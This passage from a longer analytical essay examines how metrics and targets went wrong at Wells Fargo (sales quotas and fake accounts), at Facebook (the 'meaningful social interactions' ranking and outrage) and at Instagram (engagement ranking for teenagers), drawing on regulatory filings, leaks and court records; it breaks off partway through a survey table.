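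Bonuses of this size do not explain the fraud well. The lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who had left after investigations, and found that these employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. Many staff believed they could lose their jobs for missing a goal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the weight on sales was much larger than it appeared from the bonus plan, because it included the employee's whole salary.

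### How staff met the quotas

Some bankers talked customers into second accounts they did not need, or signed up relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. Other bankers forged signatures, opened accounts without asking customers, and invented PINs to activate unauthorised debit cards.

As a kind of guardrail metric, the bank tracked the share of new accounts into which customers put money. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if that share fell below a minimum, at first 85%. Some managers treated the minimum as a target. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above 87.5%, but reminded the manager of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Some bankers faked the deposits by moving a customer's money into the new account without permission, which the bank called simulated funding.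 Some also entered false phone numbers so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach customers who might complain. John Stumpf, the chief executive, cited good survey results as a reason to trust Tolstedt's division, although the quotas had led some bankers to distort those results.

Raising the goals each year made the problem worse, because each new goal started from a total that already included worthless accounts. Suppose a region sells 100 products, 20 of which nobody wants, and its goal rises by 10% a year while real demand stays at 80. It has to sell 30 unwanted products the next year and 41 the year after, so a 21% rise in the goal more than doubles the number of unwanted products.

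The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016) reports that, by the bank's own analysis, employees had opened roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches.

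The bank gained little from these accounts. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, expected refunds of at least $2.5 million, a small sum for a bank of this size. Consultants to Wells Fargo's directors calculated that removing every unfunded or suspect account would have lowered the cross-sell metric by at most 0.04. Unused products raised the metric more. It grew by 0.11 in 2013, and the Justice Department attributed 0.04 of the increase to a newly added type of product and the remaining 0.07 to products that had been inactive for at least a year. The bank told investors that it had achieved record cross-sell.

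### Warnings from 2002 to 2015

In the summer of 2002, Wells Fargo found that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had cheated in a sales promotion, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. Several employees, including managers, resigned or lost their jobs. Dismissing everyone involved would have left the branch without staff, so the bank got its insurer to make an exception that let the rest stay. A task force then introduced ethics training and adjusted some bonus plans.

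The most important warning came in August 2004, when a manager in the bank's investigations unit wrote a report on what staff called "gaming". Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to 223. The report attributed the gaming to employees who felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared for their jobs if they missed them. It described two other banks that had revised their sales incentives and then dismissed far fewer people, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or ending its goals. The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel managers all received the report. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up, and a memorandum sent to Tolstedt that December left out its content.

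Tolstedt may not have seen the recommendation, but she probably knew about the problem. According to the Justice Department, an investigations manager wrote in 2004 that he wanted "Executive A" to be "constantly aware of this growing plague". Executive A's career matches Tolstedt's. That year Tolstedt told Stumpf in an email that a bank that rewarded staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

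All four conditions for lock-in were therefore met by August 2004 and remained so for twelve years. The evidence about the two other banks shows that an alternative existed, but it covers dismissals rather than profits, so it doesn't show how much the alternative would have cost.

The warnings later became more frequent and involved more senior people. In 2011 the bank dismissed 13 employees at a California branch. They wrote to Stumpf that their managers had condoned the cheating and that it was happening across the division. A personnel project team set up that year recommended that the bank stop raising its goals, and Tolstedt's team lowered them slightly for 2013. In 2012 regional managers asked Tolstedt to stop rewarding second checking accounts. She did not agree to test this until 2016.

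Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer, suggested in October 2012 giving branches revenue targets and letting them decide how to meet them. He had no authority to impose the idea. When Tolstedt learned that Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, had discussed sales pressure with Loughlin, she told Stevens to stop.

By late 2013 Stumpf knew that the bank was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales violations. He took this as proof that 99% were behaving well. But the figure covered only employees the bank had caught, and it dismissed another 1% every year. Internal auditors made a similar mistake in December 2013, when they rated the detection of violations "Effective" because the bank was finding and dismissing offenders.

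In May 2015, the board received a misleading count of dismissals. Its risk committee had asked how many people the bank had dismissed, and a draft presentation gave the 1% figure. Managers and lawyers removed that figure during a conference call that none of those interviewed could remember in detail. The directors heard of 230 dismissals from one investigation, but the bank had dismissed 1,229 people in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

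### Why managers kept the quotas

The bank's structure explains part of the delay. Divisions ran themselves under the motto "run it like you own it". Their risk and personnel officers reported to the division head, so the people who should have challenged Tolstedt worked for her. Lawyers handled each dismissal as a separate employment case. One member of Tolstedt's team recalled talk of abolishing the goals in 2012, but thought most colleagues believed Stumpf would never approve.

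The repeated refusals came from identifiable people who gave reasons, so the company's structure does not explain them. According to one witness, Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending an annual January sales campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. Raphaelson argued that ten poor accounts were acceptable if they produced one good one. He and Tolstedt also suspected that regional managers who complained were just haggling for easier goals. That suspicion is reasonable in a company that judges managers against their goals, and the bank could easily have tested it by dropping the goals in a few regions for a year.

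The Justice Department quotes a 2012 email in which the head of deposit products gave another reason, writing that the cross-sell metric had left Executive A "backed up against the wall". The bank had told investors for years that the metric kept rising, and would have had to explain why the growth had stopped. In 2015 executives developed a more accurate version that counted only products in use, but they never published it, partly because investors might ask about past sales. This looks more like a conscious defence of a published number than surrogation, although escalation of commitment may have contributed.

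Stumpf's doubt was more plausibly sincere, at least until 2013. After that he had the dismissal figures and press reports, but as far as the directors could tell, he ordered no inquiry into them in 2013 or 2014. In May 2015 he was still writing, "This is not systemic."

### What ended the quotas

The *Los Angeles Times* published articles on the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013. The bank lowered its goals for 2014, though not to an achievable level, and stopped selling products in packages. In February 2014 managers listed sales practices for the board as a noteworthy risk for the first time. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Allegations against staff also fell, though part of the early decline may be because the bank had paused some of its monitoring in late 2013. Publicity seems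 to have reduced the abuse considerably, but the bank kept its sales goals.

The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015. The bank only then recognised that simulated funding could cost customers money in fees, and it hired accountants to measure the damage.

On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. Five days later it announced that it would end product sales goals for its branches. Managers wanted the goals to end in January 2017, but the board brought the date forward to 1 October 2016. A new bonus plan rewarded customer service. The bank also added a simple check that it could have introduced years earlier, emailing customers whenever someone opened an account in their name.

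The $185 million in penalties alone is unlikely to have been decisive. The bank's lawyers had expected the financial costs to be modest, and they were modest for a bank of this size. But the settlement also made public the scale of the misconduct, and the directors learned from it that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people. The share price fell after the announcement and the political criticism that followed, reducing the bank's market value by about $7.8 billion, some forty times the penalties. Stumpf resigned in October, and the board eventually took more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders.

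### The cap on growth

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, restricted Wells Fargo's growth on 2 February 2018, 16 months after the quotas ended, so the restriction cannot have caused their removal. It addressed the weak oversight that had allowed the quotas to survive. By then the bank had also admitted to abuses in its car loan and mortgage businesses.

In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it had improved its governance and risk management (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The limit was $1.95 trillion (Schroeder and Anand, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*, 2025). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them that year. In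 *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, the law firm Paul, Weiss called the action unprecedented.

In February 2020 Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* explains that prosecutors would drop the criminal case if the bank kept to the settlement's terms for three years. They did not appoint an outside monitor, because regulators were already supervising the bank closely and most of its independent directors were new. The settlement made the bank's admissions part of the public record but added little to the reforms already under way.

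The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment, because it found that the bank had met the conditions for lifting it. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the regulator ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026.

An asset cap is likely to change an organisation more than a fine does. A company pays a fine once and can treat it as a cost of business, whereas a cap costs more the longer the company delays reform. As an illustration, if Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned 1% on the extra assets, the cap would have cost it about $0.6 billion in the first year, $1.2 billion in the second, and more than $16 billion over seven years, over five times the 2020 settlement. The bank could end this loss only by satisfying the regulator. A cap on the whole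 company also gives every division a reason to care about the others' controls, which the bank's motto had discouraged.

The evidence that the cap worked this way is suggestive at best. The Federal Reserve still found the bank's governance inadequate 17 months after the 2016 penalties and satisfactory after seven years under the cap, though it was judging the success of its own remedy. The bank clearly wanted the cap lifted, since Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for employees on the day it ended. But over the same years the bank replaced its chief executive and much of its board, and worked under orders from several other regulators, so nobody can isolate the cap's effect. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), credited management, the board and strict supervision together.

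The cap also did not work quickly. Wells Fargo's *CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway to enhance company's compliance*, issued when the order was new, gave 30 September 2018 as the deadline for the first outside review. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5*, Tim Sloan, who had succeeded Stumpf, played down the order's lack of an end date in a call with analysts at the time. The cap stayed in place for more than six and a half years after the review deadline, either because the repairs were very hard or because the bank could afford to make them slowly.

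## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking metric

At the end of 2017 Facebook chose a new target for its News Feed, the main stream of posts that users see. The target, called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was a points system that counted a like as one point and a long comment as 30. Facebook said the change would be good for users' well-being. Within a year its own researchers had found signs that MSI rewarded outrage, and staff began proposing ways to weaken the effect. The company adopted some of their proposals late and others only in part.

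Most of the evidence comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team, who copied internal documents before she left. The *Wall Street Journal* published articles based on them in September 2021, and she testified to the Senate on 5 October. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents.

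Facebook replied that Haugen had not worked directly on many of the problems she described. It also said, according to Fortune, that "a curated selection out of millions of documents" could not support fair conclusions. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cites a former safety worker who thought the company's internal "posting culture" made the leaks easy to misread. The documents are therefore most useful where they describe experiments or decisions.

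### Why Facebook adopted the metric

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that staff feared users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends, but one data scientist later admitted that they "never really figured out why metrics declined".

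In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason. He wrote that research suggested passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The two reasons are compatible. An employee in an internal training video spoke of an "ethical duty" to users and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two reasons imply different tests of success, and Facebook could count comments far more easily than it could measure well-being.

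The News Feed team had just over a month to choose the weights. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 on how they did it. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that who was interacting mattered more than how they interacted. The team also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if their posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual.

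Comments therefore had a high weight partly because they got the author to post again, which is weak evidence that the exchange was good for anyone reading it. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier ranking had also used likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests before the launch.

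### How the points worked

These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad, angry), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different scale for events, with 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. "Significant" meant at least five tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and shares, a photo or video. Tone did not affect the score, so a long insult earned as much as a long message of sympathy. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the two people's relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

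Suppose a birthday photograph receives 100 likes and 2 long comments. A post attacking a politician receives 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments. Leaving the relationship multipliers aside, they score:

| Post | At launch weights | With anger at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday photograph | 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 | 160 |
| Political attack | 20 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 420 | 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 |

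Setting anger to zero removes 100 points from the attack's score, but the attack still scores twice as much as the photograph because of its comments. The photograph would rank higher only if a comment were also worth less than 10 points. Cutting the comment weight alone would not be enough, because with anger at five points the attack would lead by 120 to 100 even if comments were worth nothing.

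The multipliers could reverse this result. If strangers wrote everything under the attack, its score would fall from 420 points to 126, below the photograph's 160 from friends (assuming that friends' interactions counted in full). If members of one group wrote it all, the attack would keep 210 points and still outscore the photograph.

The ranking system had to predict the interactions that MSI measured after the fact. One of its predictions, called downstream MSI, estimated how many comments and shares a post would attract as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to provoke strangers several reshares away.

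### What staff found in 2018 and 2019

By Facebook's usual measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg expected, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to Metz, a research note from November 2019 linked MSI to gains in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018.

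Facebook corrected MSI fairly quickly where it reduced usage. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was lowering the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video.

Evidence of harm built up over the same months. In the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were spreading best. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

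Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November of that year, a Facebook researcher found support for his claim. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This suggested that publishers could gain by becoming nastier, and the researcher warned that some would do so, though the correlation did not prove that MSI had made them nastier.

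An internal report from April 2019 described the same pressure on political parties. A party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, which makes a purely local explanation, such as Spain's bitter dispute over Catalan independence, less likely. Politicians may also like to blame an algorithm for their own conduct.

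Facebook data scientists studied which posts benefited from the metric and found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In 2019 they also found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts opposing vaccines.

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who neither follows nor is friends with the original author. All four conditions for lock-in were in place at the time, though staff did not yet know how much the alternative would reduce usage.

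### The weight on anger

The simplest proposal was to give angry reactions less weight. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. In July 2019, staff proposed counting angry, "wow" and "haha" reactions as one like or as nothing, because these were the most common reactions on toxic posts and misinformation.

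Removing the points for "angry" clicks would have lowered the metric's total only slightly. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the "angry" clicks would have added about 2.1 billion points before multipliers, compared with 63 billion from likes alone.

Even so, the company rejected the proposal at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". The documents don't name the person who decided. Some employees had argued that anger was a "core human emotion" and that posts provoking it might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. The idea came up again later that year, and the company again left the weights unchanged.

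In 2020 new research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook first cut every reaction to 1.5 points, then that autumn set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Better measurement contributed to these changes, but so did concern for appearances. Metz quotes a planning document from July 2020 in which staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

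After the change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Yet the company had refused to make the change for more than a year. Reluctance to rank some emotions above others explains this refusal better than a deliberate choice of profit over safety, unless managers feared a loss that they had not measured.

### Zuckerberg's limit on changing downstream MSI

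The dispute over downstream MSI offers better evidence of a deliberate choice. In early tests, weakening this prediction for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg about extending the change to other content.

She reported his answer in a memo that April: "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Neither Hagey and Horwitz nor Haugen gives the size of the expected loss, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was large.

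Zuckerberg's condition made MSI a guardrail metric for changes to MSI ranking itself. Downstream MSI was in the formula because it helped raise interactions, so removing it would probably lower them. A rule against any material fall in MSI therefore tends to block the most effective fixes, however much harm they would prevent. Zuckerberg could instead have allowed a trade-off, such as a 1% fall in MSI for a 10% fall in misinformation.

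The partial fix depended on software that could recognise political and health posts, and this software worked badly in many countries. In her testimony, transcribed in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021), Haugen estimated that 80% to 90% of this sensitive content still went through the old ranking. An internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, gives no figure but also says that the political classifier missed too much in countries at risk of violence, and it proposes removing downstream MSI from all content there for that reason.

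The team planned a one-month test on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. A quarter of these users would keep the existing ranking. The rest would receive one of three changes: no downstream MSI, a limit on fast-moving reshares, or less distribution for posts at least two reshares from the original. The team would judge the results on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on MSI and sessions (the number of times people open Facebook).

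Haugen told senators that Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI, even only in at-risk countries, if doing so affected overall MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. The planned experiment also shows that staff could still test the idea. The evidence therefore suggests that Facebook limited how widely the fix could launch but did not ban it completely.

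### "Bad for the world" and the 2020 election

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes another experiment, in which staff measured harm by asking users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate posts that reached many people as bad. A team trained a model to predict these answers and used it to move the worst posts down the feed.

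Users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", the team wrote, and it tried a second version that demoted more posts but less strongly. This version left more objectionable content in the feed than the first but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. The team seems to have weakened its own proposal before any executive had to reject it, as one would expect if everyone already knew which metrics could not fall.

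Roose and colleagues also describe a larger change that Facebook made only briefly. Days after the November 2020 presidential election, as false claims of fraud were going viral, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's quality scores for news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, who oversaw platform safety, said the company had never planned to make the emergency measures permanent.

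Facebook defended this decision in a staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It called the measures "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For instance, a limit on live videos about the election had also caught harmless videos on other subjects. The company kept some measures until February 2021 and decided to permanently stop recommending political groups.

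The comparison with closed roads fits the limit on live video better than it fits the news-quality scores, which Facebook already used in ordinary ranking at a lower weight. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen instead compared the emergency measures to a car's brakes and said the underlying behaviour would continue as long as MSI and downstream MSI remained central to ranking.

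Facebook also had reasons other than engagement for refusing a fix. It had a tool for demoting "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract floods of hateful comments. It used the tool only in groups. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had kept it off public pages because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Rosen denied this and said that a page should not suffer for its followers' comments, and that opponents could fake such comments. Facebook has also denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin argue in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company's internal documents contradict the denial.

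### Whether goals and pay depended on MSI

There is strong evidence that Facebook tied team goals to meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to an internal note from December 2017, News Feed had decided that November "to goal on meaningful interactions", and Zuckerberg announced the matching change in product managers' goals. A team that weakened MSI would have made its own goal harder to reach.

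The evidence on pay is much weaker. Haugen told senators that bonuses were tied to MSI and that this might explain the April 2020 decision, but she stressed that it was "just our interpretation", referring to herself and Jeff Horwitz of the *Journal*. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that user growth and increased sharing were two of the six factors in the staff bonus formula until early 2019. Facebook then replaced the six factors with four broad priorities, the first being progress on major social issues.

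Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020), a document for shareholders, lists essentially the same priorities for executives in 2019 and the first half of 2020. It doesn't mention MSI. None of the priorities had a fixed weight or target, and the directors who set the bonuses had full discretion. They scored the company's performance at 110% for each half of 2019.

Zuckerberg was not in the bonus plan and had a salary of $1, so a bonus cannot explain his decision. Bonuses might explain resistance from people below him. An executive's bonus also depended on an individual rating, which could multiply it by zero to three. If managers rated ordinary employees in a similar way, someone whose team missed its MSI goal could have received a smaller bonus even though the company's formula did not include the metric. This is plausible, but the published documents do not show it.

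Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, thought influence inside the company mattered more. He said executives had built large research teams because they believed knowing what was wrong would lead to change, but the teams had "run into the power of the Growth and unified Policy teams" (quoted in CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook*, 2021).

### Facebook's defence

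Facebook said that it adopted MSI because of research on well-being and that it kept refining the metric. A company representative told Michigan Public (2021) that it designed its products "to increase meaningful experiences". In the memo to staff, Facebook argued that American polarisation began decades before social media, that polarisation had fallen in some countries where many people use social media, and that polarising material also spreads on messaging apps with no ranking.

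These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. But the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that MSI rewarded publishers and parties for provoking people, and the memo barely addresses it. The memo's estimate that hate speech makes up about 0.05% of what users see does little to rebut that claim, because most content that provokes outrage doesn't break Facebook's rules.

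Lars Backstrom, the vice president for News Feed ranking, came closer to answering the researchers. He said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. This approach is reasonable if the team's tools work, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. The usual penalty for a harmful post was to halve its score, which would leave a post with a billion points at 500 million, still at the top of the feed.

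### Experiments on ranking and polarisation

The ranking could have rewarded outrage without changing people's political attitudes. In the largest test of its effect on attitudes, outside academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to alter some users' feeds around the 2020 election. *‘It’s not simple’* (Klepper, 2023) summarises the four resulting papers, published in *Science* and *Nature*.

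One experiment replaced the ranked feed with posts in chronological order. Another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of the three had a significant effect on polarisation, but removing reshares greatly reduced the amount of news people saw from untrustworthy sources. That reduction agrees with what Facebook's data scientists had found about the content of reshares. The experiments do not support the idea that removing reshares would quickly make people less hostile.

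Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said there was little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. The results support his statement, but they do not show that MSI was harmless. The researchers noted that they had studied only a few months and could not measure the effects of years of use. If political parties' messages had already become more negative for everyone, changing one person's feed for a few months would not undo that.

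By the election, Facebook had weakened downstream MSI for political content and was setting the value of an angry reaction to zero, and it then added the emergency measures. The users who kept the normal feed therefore saw a milder version of it than people had seen in 2018 and 2019, which would also make any difference between the groups smaller. But a chronological feed doesn't use MSI at all, so if ranking had a strong and rapid effect on attitudes, some change should probably still have appeared.

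A preprint from Cornell and the University of California, Berkeley, described in the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, found that X's algorithm amplified emotional posts, especially angry ones. The political posts it selected reinforced readers' negative beliefs about groups with opposing views. X's ranking weights and users differ from Facebook's, so these findings apply only loosely to Facebook.

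Together, these studies make it likely that engagement ranking changes what people see and what publishers produce, but its effect on political hostility remains uncertain. An executive in 2020 could honestly have doubted that MSI was dividing society, but had much less reason to doubt that downstream MSI was spreading false content, because Facebook's own tests had shown it.

### What changed, and what Facebook optimises now

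In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. His colleagues had written something similar in 2018 and 2019.

The announcement came a few weeks before the *Journal*'s first articles, and the cut in the anger weight came almost a year before them, so the publication of Haugen's documents did not cause either change. The August decision was partly a response to surveys in which users asked for less politics, and to criticism of Facebook's role in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

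Engagement is still central to the parts of Facebook's ranking that Meta has recently described. For example, its short-video formula includes a term for friends' reactions. Meta has also begun to adjust its short-video ranking using surveys of viewers' interests.

When Merrill and Oremus wrote about the emoji weights in 2021, Facebook did not publish the values in its formula. It often said that publishing them would help people manipulate the feed. X later released its own feed code, which makes Facebook's reason for secrecy harder to accept.

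## Instagram's engagement ranking for teenagers and the research on its harms

The harms that Facebook's staff linked to MSI were spread across politics and publishing, which made them hard to measure. Researchers at Instagram, which Meta bought in 2012, studied the app's more direct effects on teenage users' sleep, mood and self-image. They ran surveys and experiments and proposed changes. Meta rejected some and released others as settings that teenagers had to find and switch on.

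Outsiders know about this work mainly through lawsuits. In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts quoted hundreds of internal documents in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief meant to stop a judge from ending their cases before trial. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the federal judge let one district's case go ahead, which means only that a jury could reasonably accept its claims. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) is a more balanced source because that judge heard witnesses from both Meta and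 the state.

### Teenagers' time as a goal

The plaintiffs' brief quotes a line from the deposition of Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed before he took over Instagram in 2018: "Mark is suggesting that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017." A 2016 email stated that Zuckerberg had "decided" to make teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. The email is in a list of court exhibits from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026). A 2018 document had the slogan "Winning Teens = Winning Generations", and a 2024 document described recruiting new teenage users as "mission critical".

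Teenagers were commercially important because people who join young tend to stay. In one internal estimate, a user who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over a lifetime, more than a user who joined at any later teenage age. Another estimate was $270. In 2018 the company estimated that its trouble with teenagers had cost it about $12 billion in present value.

Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend. At a trial in Los Angeles in 2026, a lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Daily Journal reports that Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable. He also testified, according to KQ2, that Instagram had once had time goals but now focused on "utility and value". A milestone can be a forecast rather than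 a goal, so the document alone does not prove him wrong. But Mosseri had also written that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

The same lawyer showed documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context, and that at another point he accused the lawyer of mischaracterising him.

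### How the ranking treats a teenager

Instagram ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, as Facebook does. In June 2023 an internal research presentation stated that "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." It also stated that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults. Integrity is Meta's word for problems such as bullying, self-harm content and unwanted sexual contact.

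The formula scores each post separately, regardless of which posts appear around it. One dieting video breaks no rule, but a whole screen of them may harm a girl who already worries about her weight. A technique called listwise optimisation scores a set of posts together. For example, Instagram might have ten places to fill, with dieting videos each scoring 0.50 for one user and videos on various other subjects each scoring 0.45. If it ranks them one at a time, all ten places go to dieting videos, for a total predicted engagement of 5.0. If it instead subtracts 0.02 from a video's score for each similar one already chosen, the first three dieting videos score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 and are still chosen, but the fourth scores 0.44, below the videos on other subjects. The user gets three dieting videos and seven others, and predicted engagement falls by 7%, to 4.65. The real loss might be smaller,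 since people tire of repetition. According to an internal document in the plaintiffs' brief, Baidu, Alibaba and Kuaishou had all used the technique successfully.

Another proposal came closer to changing the objective. A team at Meta worked on a model to recognise posts likely to make people compare their looks unfavourably with others', which would have let Instagram stop recommending those posts to the users most at risk. For one teenager in ten, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, Instagram's page of suggested content. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project and that the data scientist and the engineer working on it left. The brief gives no reason for his refusal.

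Meta had guardrail metrics for safety, but their limits were looser for teenagers. Its technical documentation allowed a ranking change to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. This may have been an innocent allowance for noise. Teenagers are a smaller group, so A/B tests measure them less precisely, and a tight limit would block many harmless changes by chance. But Meta could have run larger or longer tests instead. Small losses also add up, so ten changes at the limit would worsen safety by about 2.4% for teenagers and 1% for users in general. Of the more than 100 product launches Meta made in the first half of 2021, 17 worsened integrity. Meta's algorithm expert, whom it later withdrew, agreed it was "intuitively plausible" that the limits protected teenagers less than they should.

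### What the surveys found

Meta's researchers mostly wrote of "problematic use" rather than addiction. Their definition required a person to report, "very often" or "all the time", both a lack of control or feelings of guilt over using Facebook and damage to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

| Year | Whom Meta studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, with a month of data on their activity | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% mild |
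| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2019 | 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2022 | Teenagers who used Instagram in a given week | 18.3% behaved in ways associated with problematic use; 7.4% used it so late that it probably displaced sleep |
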